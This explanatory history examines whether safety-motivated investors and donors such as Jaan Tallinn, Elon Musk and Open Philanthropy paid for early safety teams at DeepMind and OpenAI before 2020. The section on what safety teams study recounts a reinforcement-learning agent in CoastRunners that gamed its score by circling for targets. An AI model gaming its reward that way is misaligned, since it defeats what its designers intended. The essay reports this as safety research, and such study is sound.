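# Safety-motivated investors and donors behind DeepMind and OpenAI before 2020

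## What the two laboratories were, and what it means to say funders paid for safety

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence laboratories whose founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Before 2020, neither laboratory sold a widely used AI product of its own, but both had a safety team, employees who studied how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it.

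Some of the people and organisations that funded the two laboratories said they did so because of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, through accident, loss of control or misuse. A backer may have paid for a laboratory, paid for its safety team, or caused that team to exist, and evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Funding a laboratory because of AI risk is therefore not enough to show that a backer paid for its first safety team.

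### A timeline to 2019

- 2010: DeepMind starts work in London. Its entry among the members of an industry body, Partnership on AI's *DeepMind*, describes its backers as "some of the most successful technology entrepreneurs in the world".
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, which now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.
- December 2015: OpenAI opens as a nonprofit. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) named nine donors, among them Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and the cloud computing firm Amazon Web Services. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "only" a "tiny fraction" in the next few years.
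- June 2016: Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field.
- August 2016: Dario Amodei, a main author of that paper, appears among the new staff in a team update from OpenAI.
- 2016: DeepMind's safety group hires three researchers, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. Business Insider, which reported the hires, could not establish when the group had formed.
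- 2017: Paul Christiano begins leading OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In March, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announces a grant to OpenAI that comes with a board seat.
- October 2017: DeepMind launches a separate unit for the ethics of AI, with eight people.
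- February 2018: Musk resigns from OpenAI's board.
- March 2019: OpenAI forms a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns have a limit and the nonprofit keeps control.
- July 2019: Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion in that company.

### What a safety team studies

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei gave an example of this kind of problem. They described an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although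 it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The problem was the researchers' mistaken assumption that the score would stand in for winning, not a malfunction. Clark and Amodei proposed several remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or letting people judge some of its behaviour, but warned that these could also fail. For example, an agent trained on many racing games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty might apply that lesson where leaving the road is disastrous.

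*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts such accidents by cause. Some arise because the designers gave the system the wrong objective, as with the boat. Others arise because the right objective is impractical to check often, so the system runs for long stretches without proper supervision. The rest happen during learning, when a system tries a harmful action to learn its effect, or meets conditions unlike those in its training.

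This research serves both companies that want a reliable warehouse robot and people who fear that a far more capable system might escape human control. At DeepMind, Legg has led a technical safety team whose purpose, according to TIME, includes preventing a catastrophe that could follow if an AI system developed harmful goals on its own. Because the same work addresses both concerns, a paper on badly chosen objectives does not show which one motivated its funders.

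### Two explanations for the early teams

The funder explanation holds that safety-motivated funders paid for the early safety teams. Safety-motivated funders here are investors or donors whose recorded reasons for giving money included reducing AI risk. Researchers need salaries, and a laboratory without customers has to find the money elsewhere. OpenAI's founders presented this as an advantage, since research free of financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. At least one funder also set out its reasons for paying. Open Philanthropy (2017) argued that close involvement with a leading laboratory was among its best ways to increase the amount of work on AI risk, both inside that laboratory and beyond it, because safety research would gain legitimacy and offer better careers. It had in mind industry organisations that were explicitly working toward transformative AI, advancing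 the state of the art and employing top researchers, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.

According to the customer explanation, laboratories did safety work because products and paying users required it. People stop paying for a system that behaves badly, and its seller may face lawsuits, regulators and bad press. OpenAI's later history lends this some support. In June 2020 it released an API, a service that let other companies' software send text to its models and receive text back. By December, OpenAI (2020) had put one executive, Mira Murati, in charge of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called safety a key part of the job. Murati argued that putting models into products gave the company experience with deploying them safely. Earlier evidence comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, a research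 group inside a company that already had an enormous number of users.

Once a laboratory has both safety-motivated funders and paying customers, either could be the reason it has a safety team. The reason is easier to identify before 2020, when outside customers were mostly missing. When OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit company, it was still concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products", and it already counted safety as one of the three main areas in which its roughly 100 employees worked. Its first commercial product, the API, came later. DeepMind did have sales, £265.5 million in 2019, but its main customer was the company that owned it, and Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) attributed the growth in that revenue largely to research and development for its owner.

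The separation is not perfect. DeepMind's work affected the public before 2020, and SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) linked DeepMind's new ethics unit to criticism over the improper use of health data. This is close to what we would expect if the customer explanation were right, although such a unit is not a safety team in the sense used here. A laboratory may also prepare for customers it does not yet have. Microsoft's July 2019 investment came with commercial rights, so the last months of the period are less informative than the earlier years.

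Even if customers do not explain the safety teams, it does not follow that funders do. Google had enough money to pay for safety work without an investor who was worried about AI. OpenAI's first donors included Amazon Web Services and the Indian technology company Infosys, alongside individuals who had spoken about the dangers of AI. The founders and researchers may have wanted safety teams themselves and paid for them with whatever money was available.

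### What investors and donors can ask for

An investor who buys part of a company gets a claim on its future profits, the chance to sell that claim, and any other rights the two sides agree on. In a Series A, a young company's first large investment round, those rights often include a board seat. A large investor can obtain extensive rights, as Microsoft did in its 2019 agreement with OpenAI. According to the court order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft paid $1 billion for an interest in the company with rights to up to $20 billion of its profits. Related terms made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier and gave it a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one of the models.

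OpenAI's investors had to sign agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter, the published statement of its mission, came before their returns. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in.

A donor gives money and gets no financial stake in return. Unless the donor attaches conditions, the gift is general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. The recipient of an earmarked grant may spend it only on a named purpose, such as safety research. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune (2025) in comments about OpenAI that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from choosing to become a for-profit company, and compared the donor to a parent whose grown child picks a career.

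Written terms change this. The order in *Musk v. Altman* discusses a donor who endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the chair would pass to another medical school if the university did not meet the terms. The university took the money but failed to hire a qualified person, and a California court allowed the donor to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers drew on that case in allowing Musk's claim against OpenAI to proceed. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so it remained undecided what his gifts had legally bound OpenAI to do.

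Neither investors nor donors get control over a laboratory's safety work by default. A shareholder's ordinary rights protect the value of the shares. A donor's ordinary rights, where they exist at all, protect the charity's stated purpose, which at OpenAI was broad enough to cover nearly everything the laboratory did. When a larger company buys the laboratory, early investors are paid for their shares and lose their vote. A donor's influence ends when the gift is spent.

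A board seat offers more lasting influence. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's rules for charities show what its directors do. The California Attorney General advises that staff may run a charity's daily operations while the directors keep ultimate authority over everything it does. The board may not sign that authority away, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin's guide for nonprofit directors. Directors therefore see the budget and the plans, and they can object before a decision is final. They also owe a duty of loyalty to the charity, so a director who arrives with a funder's grant may not simply carry out the funder's wishes. Each director has only one vote, and OpenAI's nonprofit had eight directors in March 2019. A single director could press for more safety research and question its absence, but could not order any.

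### Four tests

Each funder in this history can be put to the same four tests.

1. The motive test: did the funder put the worry about AI risk on record at the time? A letter, interview or grant page from the period counts for most. Recollections count for less, especially after AI became famous and the founders of OpenAI went to court against each other. Even the best histories depend on them in part. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and also on critics and rivals.
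2. The timing test: was the money still there when the safety team formed? For an investor this means asking whether the stake had already been sold and the cash spent. For a donor it means asking whether the gift was still paying bills. Uncertain starting dates, such as that of DeepMind's safety group, limit how firmly anyone can answer.
3. The control test: did the funder tie the money to safety work, or obtain influence over it? An earmark or a board seat would count. A general hope that the laboratory would be careful would not.
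4. The counterfactual test: would the team probably have existed without this money? Nobody can observe the answer directly. The useful evidence is who first proposed the team, who else was able to pay for it, and whether similar laboratories without such funders built one anyway.

The counterfactual test is the hardest to pass, and even a gift earmarked for safety can fail it. Suppose a laboratory had already set aside $1 million for safety research when a donor gave it $1 million for the same purpose. The laboratory could spend the gift on safety as required and move its own million to something else. The donor's money would then pay for all of the laboratory's safety research without increasing the amount.

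The tests can give very different answers about the same funder, as a hypothetical example shows. Ana, who has made a fortune in software, publishes an essay in 2011 warning that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The same month she gives $3 million to a small nonprofit laboratory, with no conditions and no board seat, and tells a newspaper that she gave it for the reasons in the essay. The laboratory spends all the money on robotics and rent by 2014. In 2016 the chief scientist, who had wanted a safety team since before the laboratory opened, uses a new government grant to hire three people for one.

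Ana easily passes the motive test, but she fails the timing test by two years and the control test completely. She probably fails the counterfactual test too, since the chief scientist wanted the team anyway and the government paid for it. However, without her $3 million the laboratory might have closed in 2012 and never had a safety team. If so, she deserves some credit for the laboratory's survival, but that is different from paying for its safety work. If she had required the laboratory to spend a third of the gift on a safety researcher, she would have passed the control test, and the remaining question would be whether the laboratory would have hired that person anyway.

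## Tallinn, Thiel and Musk as early investors in DeepMind

Among DeepMind's early investors, Jaan Tallinn comes closest to the hypothetical Ana. He is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. He was already afraid of what advanced AI might do when he invested in DeepMind, and he also sat on its board. Elon Musk bought shares too and has given a similar reason, although the evidence for his motive is weaker. Peter Thiel, who invested before either of them, appears to have had other reasons. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, at least two years before the company's earliest safety hires with a known date.

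### The rounds from 2010 to 2013

DeepMind's legal entity began as Friars 2022 Limited and changed its name in November 2010. It registered Hassabis as a director and Suleyman as secretary that December, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. The founders needed money to hire researchers and had little hope of raising it in London, so Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for investors.

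Legg already had friends who took the idea of superhuman machines seriously, and a *Book Review* of Mallaby's history in the newsletter Millicosm describes how they helped DeepMind find funding. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had founded a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but by this time it worked on the dangers of such machines. He introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

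DeepMind got its first funding through an introduction by one of the people most worried about AI risk. The introduction shows something about the founders' circle, but it doesn't show that Thiel invested out of the same worry, so his reasons need separate evidence.

Later investors included Musk, Tallinn and Horizons Ventures, the Hong Kong firm that invests for the businessman Li Ka-shing. Tallinn has corrected the common impression that he and Thiel financed DeepMind together from the start. By his account, his fund missed the Series A, took part in the Series B and Series C, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

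The table lists the dated share issues in Companies House's public register entry, *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, for early 2012 and for 2013.

| Date of share issue | Total face value of all shares afterwards |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2012 | £929.31 |
| 1 February 2012 | £931.12 |
| 12 March 2012 | £1,058.24 |
| 2 December 2013 | £1,550.62 |

The total face value of DeepMind's shares has almost nothing to do with what investors paid, but it tracks how many shares existed. If each share kept the same face value, the number of shares grew by about 14 percent between 31 January and 12 March 2012, and by about another 47 percent by December 2013. An investor who held 10 percent in March 2012 would have had to buy more shares to keep the same say in DeepMind. Otherwise, their stake would have fallen to just under 7 percent by the end of 2013.

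The list omits the buyers, the prices and the round each issue belonged to. The cluster in early 2012 and the issue in December 2013 could be the Series B and Series C that Tallinn joined, but that is a guess from the dates. Companies House also lists a change in December 2013 to the rights attached to some of DeepMind's shares. A company might do that for a new investor or to prepare for a sale, and DeepMind was close to a sale by then.

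A second review of Mallaby's book, *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, describes DeepMind's finances as adequate in 2010 and increasingly tight after that. Thiel stopped investing in late 2012. According to the Millicosm review, Hassabis was by then spending half his time looking for money in California, and he hated it. Neither review gives the size of any round or a percentage for Thiel or Musk. Both suggest that DeepMind struggled to raise enough, which is relevant to judging the effect of Tallinn's money.

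### When Tallinn began to worry

Accounts differ on whether Tallinn was worried about AI before he invested in DeepMind. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he already believed AI was a threat when he started investing in AI companies. Kahn's *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) instead reports that being an early investor in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns". If Kahn were right, Tallinn would have funded DeepMind as an ordinary technology investor, not out of concern for safety.

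Tallinn's interviews support the first account. In April 2026 he told the podcast Manifold that he had come across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008, while he was still at Skype. The essays were hard to follow because they were mixed with Robin Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog the two men shared. Tallinn wrote a program that sorted Yudkowsky's essays by date, annotated the links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying. Eventually Tallinn concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than he himself could read, and emailed him. They met in 2009. Semafor reports that the meeting took place that March at a restaurant in San Francisco airport and lasted four hours, and that Tallinn had been a sceptic until then.

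Tallinn was persuaded by the argument about recursive self-improvement, which he credits to I. J. Good, writing in 1965. A machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could do the same, and people might lose control of the result before they understood what was happening. In a conversation at a 2018 conference, published as *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (Labenz and Tallinn, 2018), Tallinn said that he looks for a bug in such an argument, as he would in a program, and gives the argument some weight if he cannot find one.

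All of this is recollection, most of it given after AI had become famous, but one document dates from the time. On 10 May 2011 Tallinn spoke by telephone with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Karnofsky doubted that Yudkowsky's institute was worth supporting, and Tallinn defended it. In the notes of the call, which both men edited, Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who wants to be saved and does not much care whether the cure has other uses. He also said that Yudkowsky's institute had first brought the problem to his attention.

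By then DeepMind had existed under its own name for only six months. Tallinn believes he has known Hassabis since about 2011, so even their acquaintance began some two years after the airport meeting. This order of events is clear enough to reject Kahn's version. Kahn also listed Tallinn among the early backers of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that Tallinn offered to fund safety research there and ultimately gave no money. Kahn makes both claims in sentences comparing Tallinn to Musk, which may explain the mistakes.

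According to the 2011 notes, Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and was on OpenAI's staff five years later, suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might come up with insights that made the institute's research irrelevant. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except possibly at Google, and said he would look instead to neuroscientists and to startups working on AGI. DeepMind, whose chief executive had just finished research in neuroscience, fits that description fairly well. Tallinn also said that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of between two and five. He evidently thought a company could be one of them, which helps explain why someone who feared AGI would buy shares in a business that meant to build it.

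### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy as an investor was "to displace money that doesn't care". He explained his reasoning more fully in *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found.

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money, from pension funds, banks and endowments, and has a legal duty to seek the highest return for those investors. The people who run the firm may privately worry about a technology, but their investors can sue them if they let that worry reduce profits. An angel investor, a wealthy person who invests their own money, owes no such duty and is free to lose all of it.

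The founders of an AI company may have an opportunity to make money in a way they think is dangerous, such as a military contract, which was Tallinn's example. Shareholders who have to maximise profit will push for it, while a shareholder like Tallinn can tell the founders to turn it down. The more of the company such people own, the easier it is for the founders to do what they think is right. The argument therefore depends on the founders being concerned themselves. Tallinn said that he trusted founders more than venture capitalists, and that he had seen many who worried about the potentially dangerous technology they were building.

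Tallinn also sometimes made a small investment just to gain access to a company, so that he could bring its engineers together with people who studied AI risk. He has joked that he invested in AI companies to hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and added that he had literally done so.

Tallinn argued that DeepMind would have raised the money from someone else if he had not invested, so his investment changed who owned the company but left its speed about the same. He was responding to the objection that people who fear AI should not fund it, because the money pays for researchers and computers whatever the investor's motives.

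Whether he is right depends on how much other money is available. Suppose a laboratory wants to raise £10 million and ordinary investors are willing to put in £12 million. If the founders accept £1 million from Tallinn, ordinary investors supply £9 million instead of £10 million, and research goes no faster. But if ordinary investors are willing to put in only £8 million, his £1 million brings the total to £9 million, and the laboratory has an extra £1 million to spend on building AI.

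DeepMind in 2012 and 2013 looks more like the second case. Its first backer had declined to invest further, its home city offered little funding, and its chief executive was spending half his working life on fundraising. But by the end of that period, Facebook and Google both wanted to buy the whole company. Without investors like Tallinn, Hassabis might have sold earlier. In that case, their money probably kept DeepMind independent for longer, though any effect on the speed of its work is harder to guess. Without the size of the rounds, nobody can say how much of Tallinn's stake would otherwise have gone to another investor.

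Tallinn also answers the objection by keeping his investments small. On Manifold in 2024, he said that his main constraint is not to accelerate the companies, so he is never a major investor. His stake of about 1 percent in DeepMind fits that rule. His role at Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, fits it less well, since he led its $124 million Series A in 2021.

The rule also conflicts with the plan. An investor who supplies 1 percent of a company's capital can displace at most that much money from investors who don't care about safety. To shift the balance among the shareholders, he would need a large stake, which would speed up the work if the company were short of funds.

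He had his own doubts about mixing profit with safety. In the 2018 conversation he said that his support went almost entirely to nonprofits, because anyone with two goals has to trade one against the other. He thought that startups promising to turn fundamental AI research into a commercial advantage almost never succeeded. The most capable AI groups, he said, had been in universities or in walled-off parts of large, cash-rich companies. DeepMind, by then part of Google, fitted the second description. Over about ten years he had given money to between 10 and 20 organisations and projects concerned with threats to human survival. Those gifts funded safety research far more directly than his DeepMind shares did.

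### Why Thiel and Musk invested

Thiel knew Yudkowsky, so he had very probably heard the case for AI risk, but that does not appear to be why he invested. According to the LessWrong review, he was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it went so clearly against prevailing opinion. He later declined to invest more because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

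The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone could call DeepMind mainstream in 2012. A possible explanation is that AlexNet, an image recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, appeared that year and set companies competing to hire AI researchers. An investor looking for overlooked ideas would see that competition as a sign to leave. Someone who had invested to make AI safer would want to stay, because a crowded field is harder to influence and the one careful company in it needs more support. Thiel's exit from the later rounds is therefore decent evidence that he joined the first one because he thought others had overlooked DeepMind, rather than to make AI safer.

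No statement connects Horizons Ventures' investment with AI risk, so it is not a safety-motivated funder by the definition used here. Horizons Ventures and Founders Fund were both venture capital firms, the kind of investor that Tallinn hoped to displace. Founders Fund had already taken part in the Series A by the time he arrived.

Musk's motive is less clear. He met Hassabis in 2012 and has said he invested to watch how the field developed. He gave that explanation after the sale to Google, and wanting to watch a field is a weaker motive than wanting to make it safe, although the two can go together. Kahn traces Musk's fear of AI, like Tallinn's, to his time as a DeepMind investor. If Kahn is right, fear could hardly have been Musk's reason for investing. But Kahn was wrong about Tallinn in the same sentence, so his claim is not strong evidence that Musk had a different motive.

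Musk owned only a small stake in DeepMind, according to the Millicosm review, and he boasted about it to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. This brought DeepMind to Google's attention. When Google moved to buy the company, Musk tried to buy it himself in early 2014. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby's description of the bid as an attempt "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", and Mallaby's doubt about the motive seems fair. Mallaby also writes that Musk was still bitter a year later, and that if he could not be the one to build AI, he wanted nobody to. Musk later called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game of that name.

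Hassabis seems to have turned Musk down mainly because Google could credibly promise computing power. Musk would have had to raise a great deal of money, and it was doubtful that he could without Thiel's support. The LessWrong reviewer notes that Mallaby says little about the decision, and that other sources conflict over which buyer offered DeepMind more autonomy. Price was not the deciding factor, since Facebook had offered more than Google. Hassabis rejected Facebook after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

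Tallinn is the only investor whose concern about AI risk was documented at the time. Musk counts as safety-motivated based on his own later statements, though rivalry was also a considerable motive. Thiel and Horizons do not count as safety-motivated.

### What a small shareholder could change

A shareholder with about 1 percent of a British company has very little formal power. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes cast, and changing the articles of association, the company's internal rulebook, takes three quarters. Even forcing the directors to call a shareholders' meeting takes 5 percent. An investment agreement can add special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, but these usually go to the investors who supply most of the money.

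Small shareholders who objected to DeepMind's sale to Google could do little except find another buyer. The shareholders passed resolutions on the company's articles in December 2013 and again in January 2014, and they dealt with the appointment of a new director on 24 January, two days before Google confirmed the purchase. A one percent stake could not have blocked any of this. Musk's position was no better, which helps to explain why he tried to stop the sale by bidding for the company.

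Tallinn had a seat on DeepMind's board. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from a conference on AI safety in Singapore, describes him as a former "investor director" of the company, which normally means a director whom investors have the right to appoint. The biography gives no dates. Such a seat gives directors early knowledge of the company's plans but not the freedom to act as they like, since British law requires every director to promote the success of the company for its shareholders as a whole.

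Tallinn's actions as a DeepMind board member are largely undocumented. Board minutes are private, and when he has talked about his influence on AI companies, he has described conversations and introductions rather than votes. Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* (2019) includes one such conversation, in which someone at DeepMind told him that AGI must be 300 years away because researchers had to wait a week for the results of an experiment. Tallinn added that this person no longer thought so. The story shows that he discussed the future of AI with DeepMind staff, but faster tools seem to have changed the person's mind.

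In 2026 he said that he saw himself as someone who tries to catalyse good things, and that he did not think he could make one of the companies do something it did not want to do. By then he had also grown warier of board seats. He had turned one down at Anthropic because he expected a conflict of interest with his work for groups such as the Future of Life Institute.

The best evidence, a remark by Tallinn in the Palladium interview, suggests that DeepMind employed no one to work on safety while he was a shareholder. He said that people at OpenAI had been concerned about safety from the start, whereas DeepMind "tacked this capability on later". He added that he talked to the people involved a lot and that they were very competent. As a former director still in touch with the team, he was well placed to know, and he had good reason to mention it if DeepMind had hired a safety researcher during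 his time on the board.

But "later" could mean 2012 as easily as 2015, and Business Insider could not find out when the group had formed. Legg had been part of Yudkowsky's circle before DeepMind existed, and he may well have worked on safety himself without anyone calling it a team. Most likely, some of the people who ran DeepMind cared about safety before the sale, but nobody yet worked on it full-time.

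Tallinn appears to pass the motive test easily, but he fails the timing test. Google's purchase turned his shares into cash for him, and none of that cash went to DeepMind. He has a partial claim on control, since he had a board seat and a voice, but there is no sign that he made his investment conditional on safety work. He does better on the counterfactual test. DeepMind was short of money in 2012 and 2013, and any investor who helped it through those years deserves some credit for its surviving long enough to have a safety team. Founders Fund has a stronger claim to that credit because it invested earlier, though its motive had nothing to do with safety.

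### "Plan A failed"

By April 2023 Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, and he told Semafor that this strategy, his "Plan A," had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking the industry to pause its most advanced research for six months. He spoke of a dissonance between being concerned in private and avoiding any public step to address the concern.

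This is a verdict on the whole strategy, and it applies only loosely to DeepMind. By 2023 Tallinn had owned no part of DeepMind for nine years, so the company's silence that year cannot show what a safety-minded shareholder would have achieved by staying. The DeepMind case does reveal a weakness in the argument about displacing money, which depends on the investor still being a shareholder when the dangerous decision comes. In January 2014 Google became the sole owner, and the careful investor left along with the indifferent ones.

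In his complaint, Tallinn also assumes that the laboratories he invested in would have behaved differently if they had listened to him. Later, on a podcast in April 2026, he called Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies would not regulate themselves. When the host asked whether he had played a part in the decision, he said he had not done so directly. He explained that Anthropic's board had grown and each investor had less and less of a voice.

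He has also offered an explanation for what went wrong at DeepMind in particular that is unrelated to shareholders. In the same interview, he said that Hassabis had for a while planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop at some point and use that lead to make the technology safe. For someone who feared AGI, this was a good reason to back DeepMind, and a better one than displacing other investors, because under the plan one careful laboratory would be far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. Mallaby describes a similar hope, in which Hassabis would gather the best researchers into a single secluded team.

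The plan only worked without a close rival. Tallinn says it stopped working once OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others, because researchers and ideas moved between the companies and none of them could get far ahead. A laboratory that slowed down on its own would drop out of the race. Musk, who had owned shares in DeepMind and had tried to buy it in the name of safety, co-founded OpenAI.

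## Who paid for DeepMind's safety team after Google bought the company

Google paid for DeepMind's safety team. Google owned the whole company from early 2014, bought nearly everything DeepMind sold, and lent it the money to cover its losses. The earliest safety hires with a known date were in 2016, about two years after Tallinn, Musk and Thiel stopped being investors. If they helped the team after the sale, it was through the terms of the sale, which included a board to oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's technology.

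### What the sellers received

Reports differ on how much Google paid for DeepMind. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the magazine 1843, put the price at $600 million. Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020) put it at £400 million, roughly $650 million at the time of the sale.

Hodson reports that the company raised £2 million at the start, including £1.4 million from Thiel, and that Thiel and other early investors earned a 5,000 percent return. At that rate, Thiel's £1.4 million became about £70 million. Tallinn bought his shares later, presumably at a higher price, so his percentage return was probably lower. His stake of about 1 percent was worth some £4 million if all shares sold for the same price.

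The sale also changed who legally controlled the company. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows that on 3 February 2014, eight days after Google confirmed the purchase, DeepMind filed notices ending the directorships of Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman. All three continued to run the laboratory. But directors control a British company, and a sole shareholder can appoint and remove them, so from then on the founders needed a contract to hold Google to any commitment.

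### The conditions, and who asked for them

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating that contract. According to Hodson, DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity that could use Google's money and computers without giving up control. In the year before the purchase, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It placed any core AGI technology DeepMind built under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board and barred Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Hodson's source for this was one person familiar with the deal, who thought the legal protection was solid. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

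The founders appear to have asked for these conditions. In January 2014 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of any deal, according to coverage quoted on the blog Afflictor. Millicosm's *Book review* of Mallaby's history describes Hassabis bargaining for autonomy as well as money, because he did not fully trust Google with what might become the most powerful technology in history. He also doubted that such a large organisation could make good decisions quickly. LessWrong's *Book review* names Suleyman as the founder most eager to press Google for a board, although he was never much of a believer in superintelligence. He worried consistently about other large risks from AI.

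This evidence is less independent than it looks. Both reviews rest on Mallaby, who relied partly on Hassabis's recollections, and a founder is likely to remember such conditions as his own idea. The 2014 report does not have that problem, although its source may well have been someone at DeepMind. Tallinn could have argued for the board in private, especially if he was still a director in 2013, but no investor gets the credit in any of these accounts.

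Google probably agreed to the ethics board because it had competition. Facebook had offered more money, so Hassabis could choose a buyer on grounds other than price, and he would have had much less bargaining power if Google had been the only bidder. Facebook may have unintentionally done more for the ethics board than any of DeepMind's shareholders did. If Facebook's extra money would have gone to the shareholders, they accepted a lower price so that DeepMind could go to the buyer its founders preferred.

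### The ethics board in practice

Google and DeepMind kept the names of the board's members secret. Another of Hodson's sources, who was close to both companies, said all three founders sat on it. Hassabis had also invited outsiders. Millicosm's review reports that he asked Musk to join partly to prevent hard feelings after the failed bid, and mentions a tense meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

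Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended that meeting, where he and Musk heard DeepMind's plans. Both were among the donors when OpenAI opened in December 2015. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Hassabis had invited them in good faith and that they used what they had heard "to double-cross him".

This episode weakens the case that the investors made DeepMind safer. Musk was one of the two early shareholders who arguably had a safety motive, and the ethics board gave him a way to keep monitoring DeepMind after he had sold his shares. Instead he helped to found a rival, which undid the plan for one careful laboratory to stay well ahead of the others.

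Accounts of the board's later years conflict. In March 2019, Hodson described it as a working legal safeguard, while the Millicosm reviewer calls the oversight plan a complete failure. Both could be right. The agreement covered AGI, which DeepMind had not built, so nobody had yet needed to enforce it. Hodson reports no decisions by the board.

Google found it easier to take over the parts of DeepMind that had nothing to do with AGI. In February 2016 Suleyman set up a health division, whose main product, Streams, was meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He appointed an Independent Review Panel to oversee the division, and promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. One member, Mike Bracken, wanted the panel to have the powers of a company's non-executive directors. According to people familiar with the conversation,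 Suleyman scoffed, and Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was just for show. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of the incident, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its oversight was stronger than Bracken had expected because members were free to speak publicly.

In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and, days later, that DeepMind's health division would join it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent. The safety team was in a similar position, because an agreement about who controlled AGI did not prevent Google from moving the team, merging it or ceasing to pay for it.

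### Project Mario

The founders evidently did not think the 2013 agreement was enough, since they spent years trying to get DeepMind a legal form that would make it more independent of Google. Mallaby calls these talks Project Mario. According to Invezz (2021), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, the founders believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. They proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. The Journal reported that they told staff about the plan to separate during a company retreat in Scotland in 2017.

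It was a difficult time to ask. Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, sympathised with DeepMind but was no longer very active in the business. The LessWrong reviewer describes significant tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who ran Google and seemed rather short-sighted about AI. DeepMind's losses were also growing quickly. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, had already halted an expensive plan to build an internet service, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" next.

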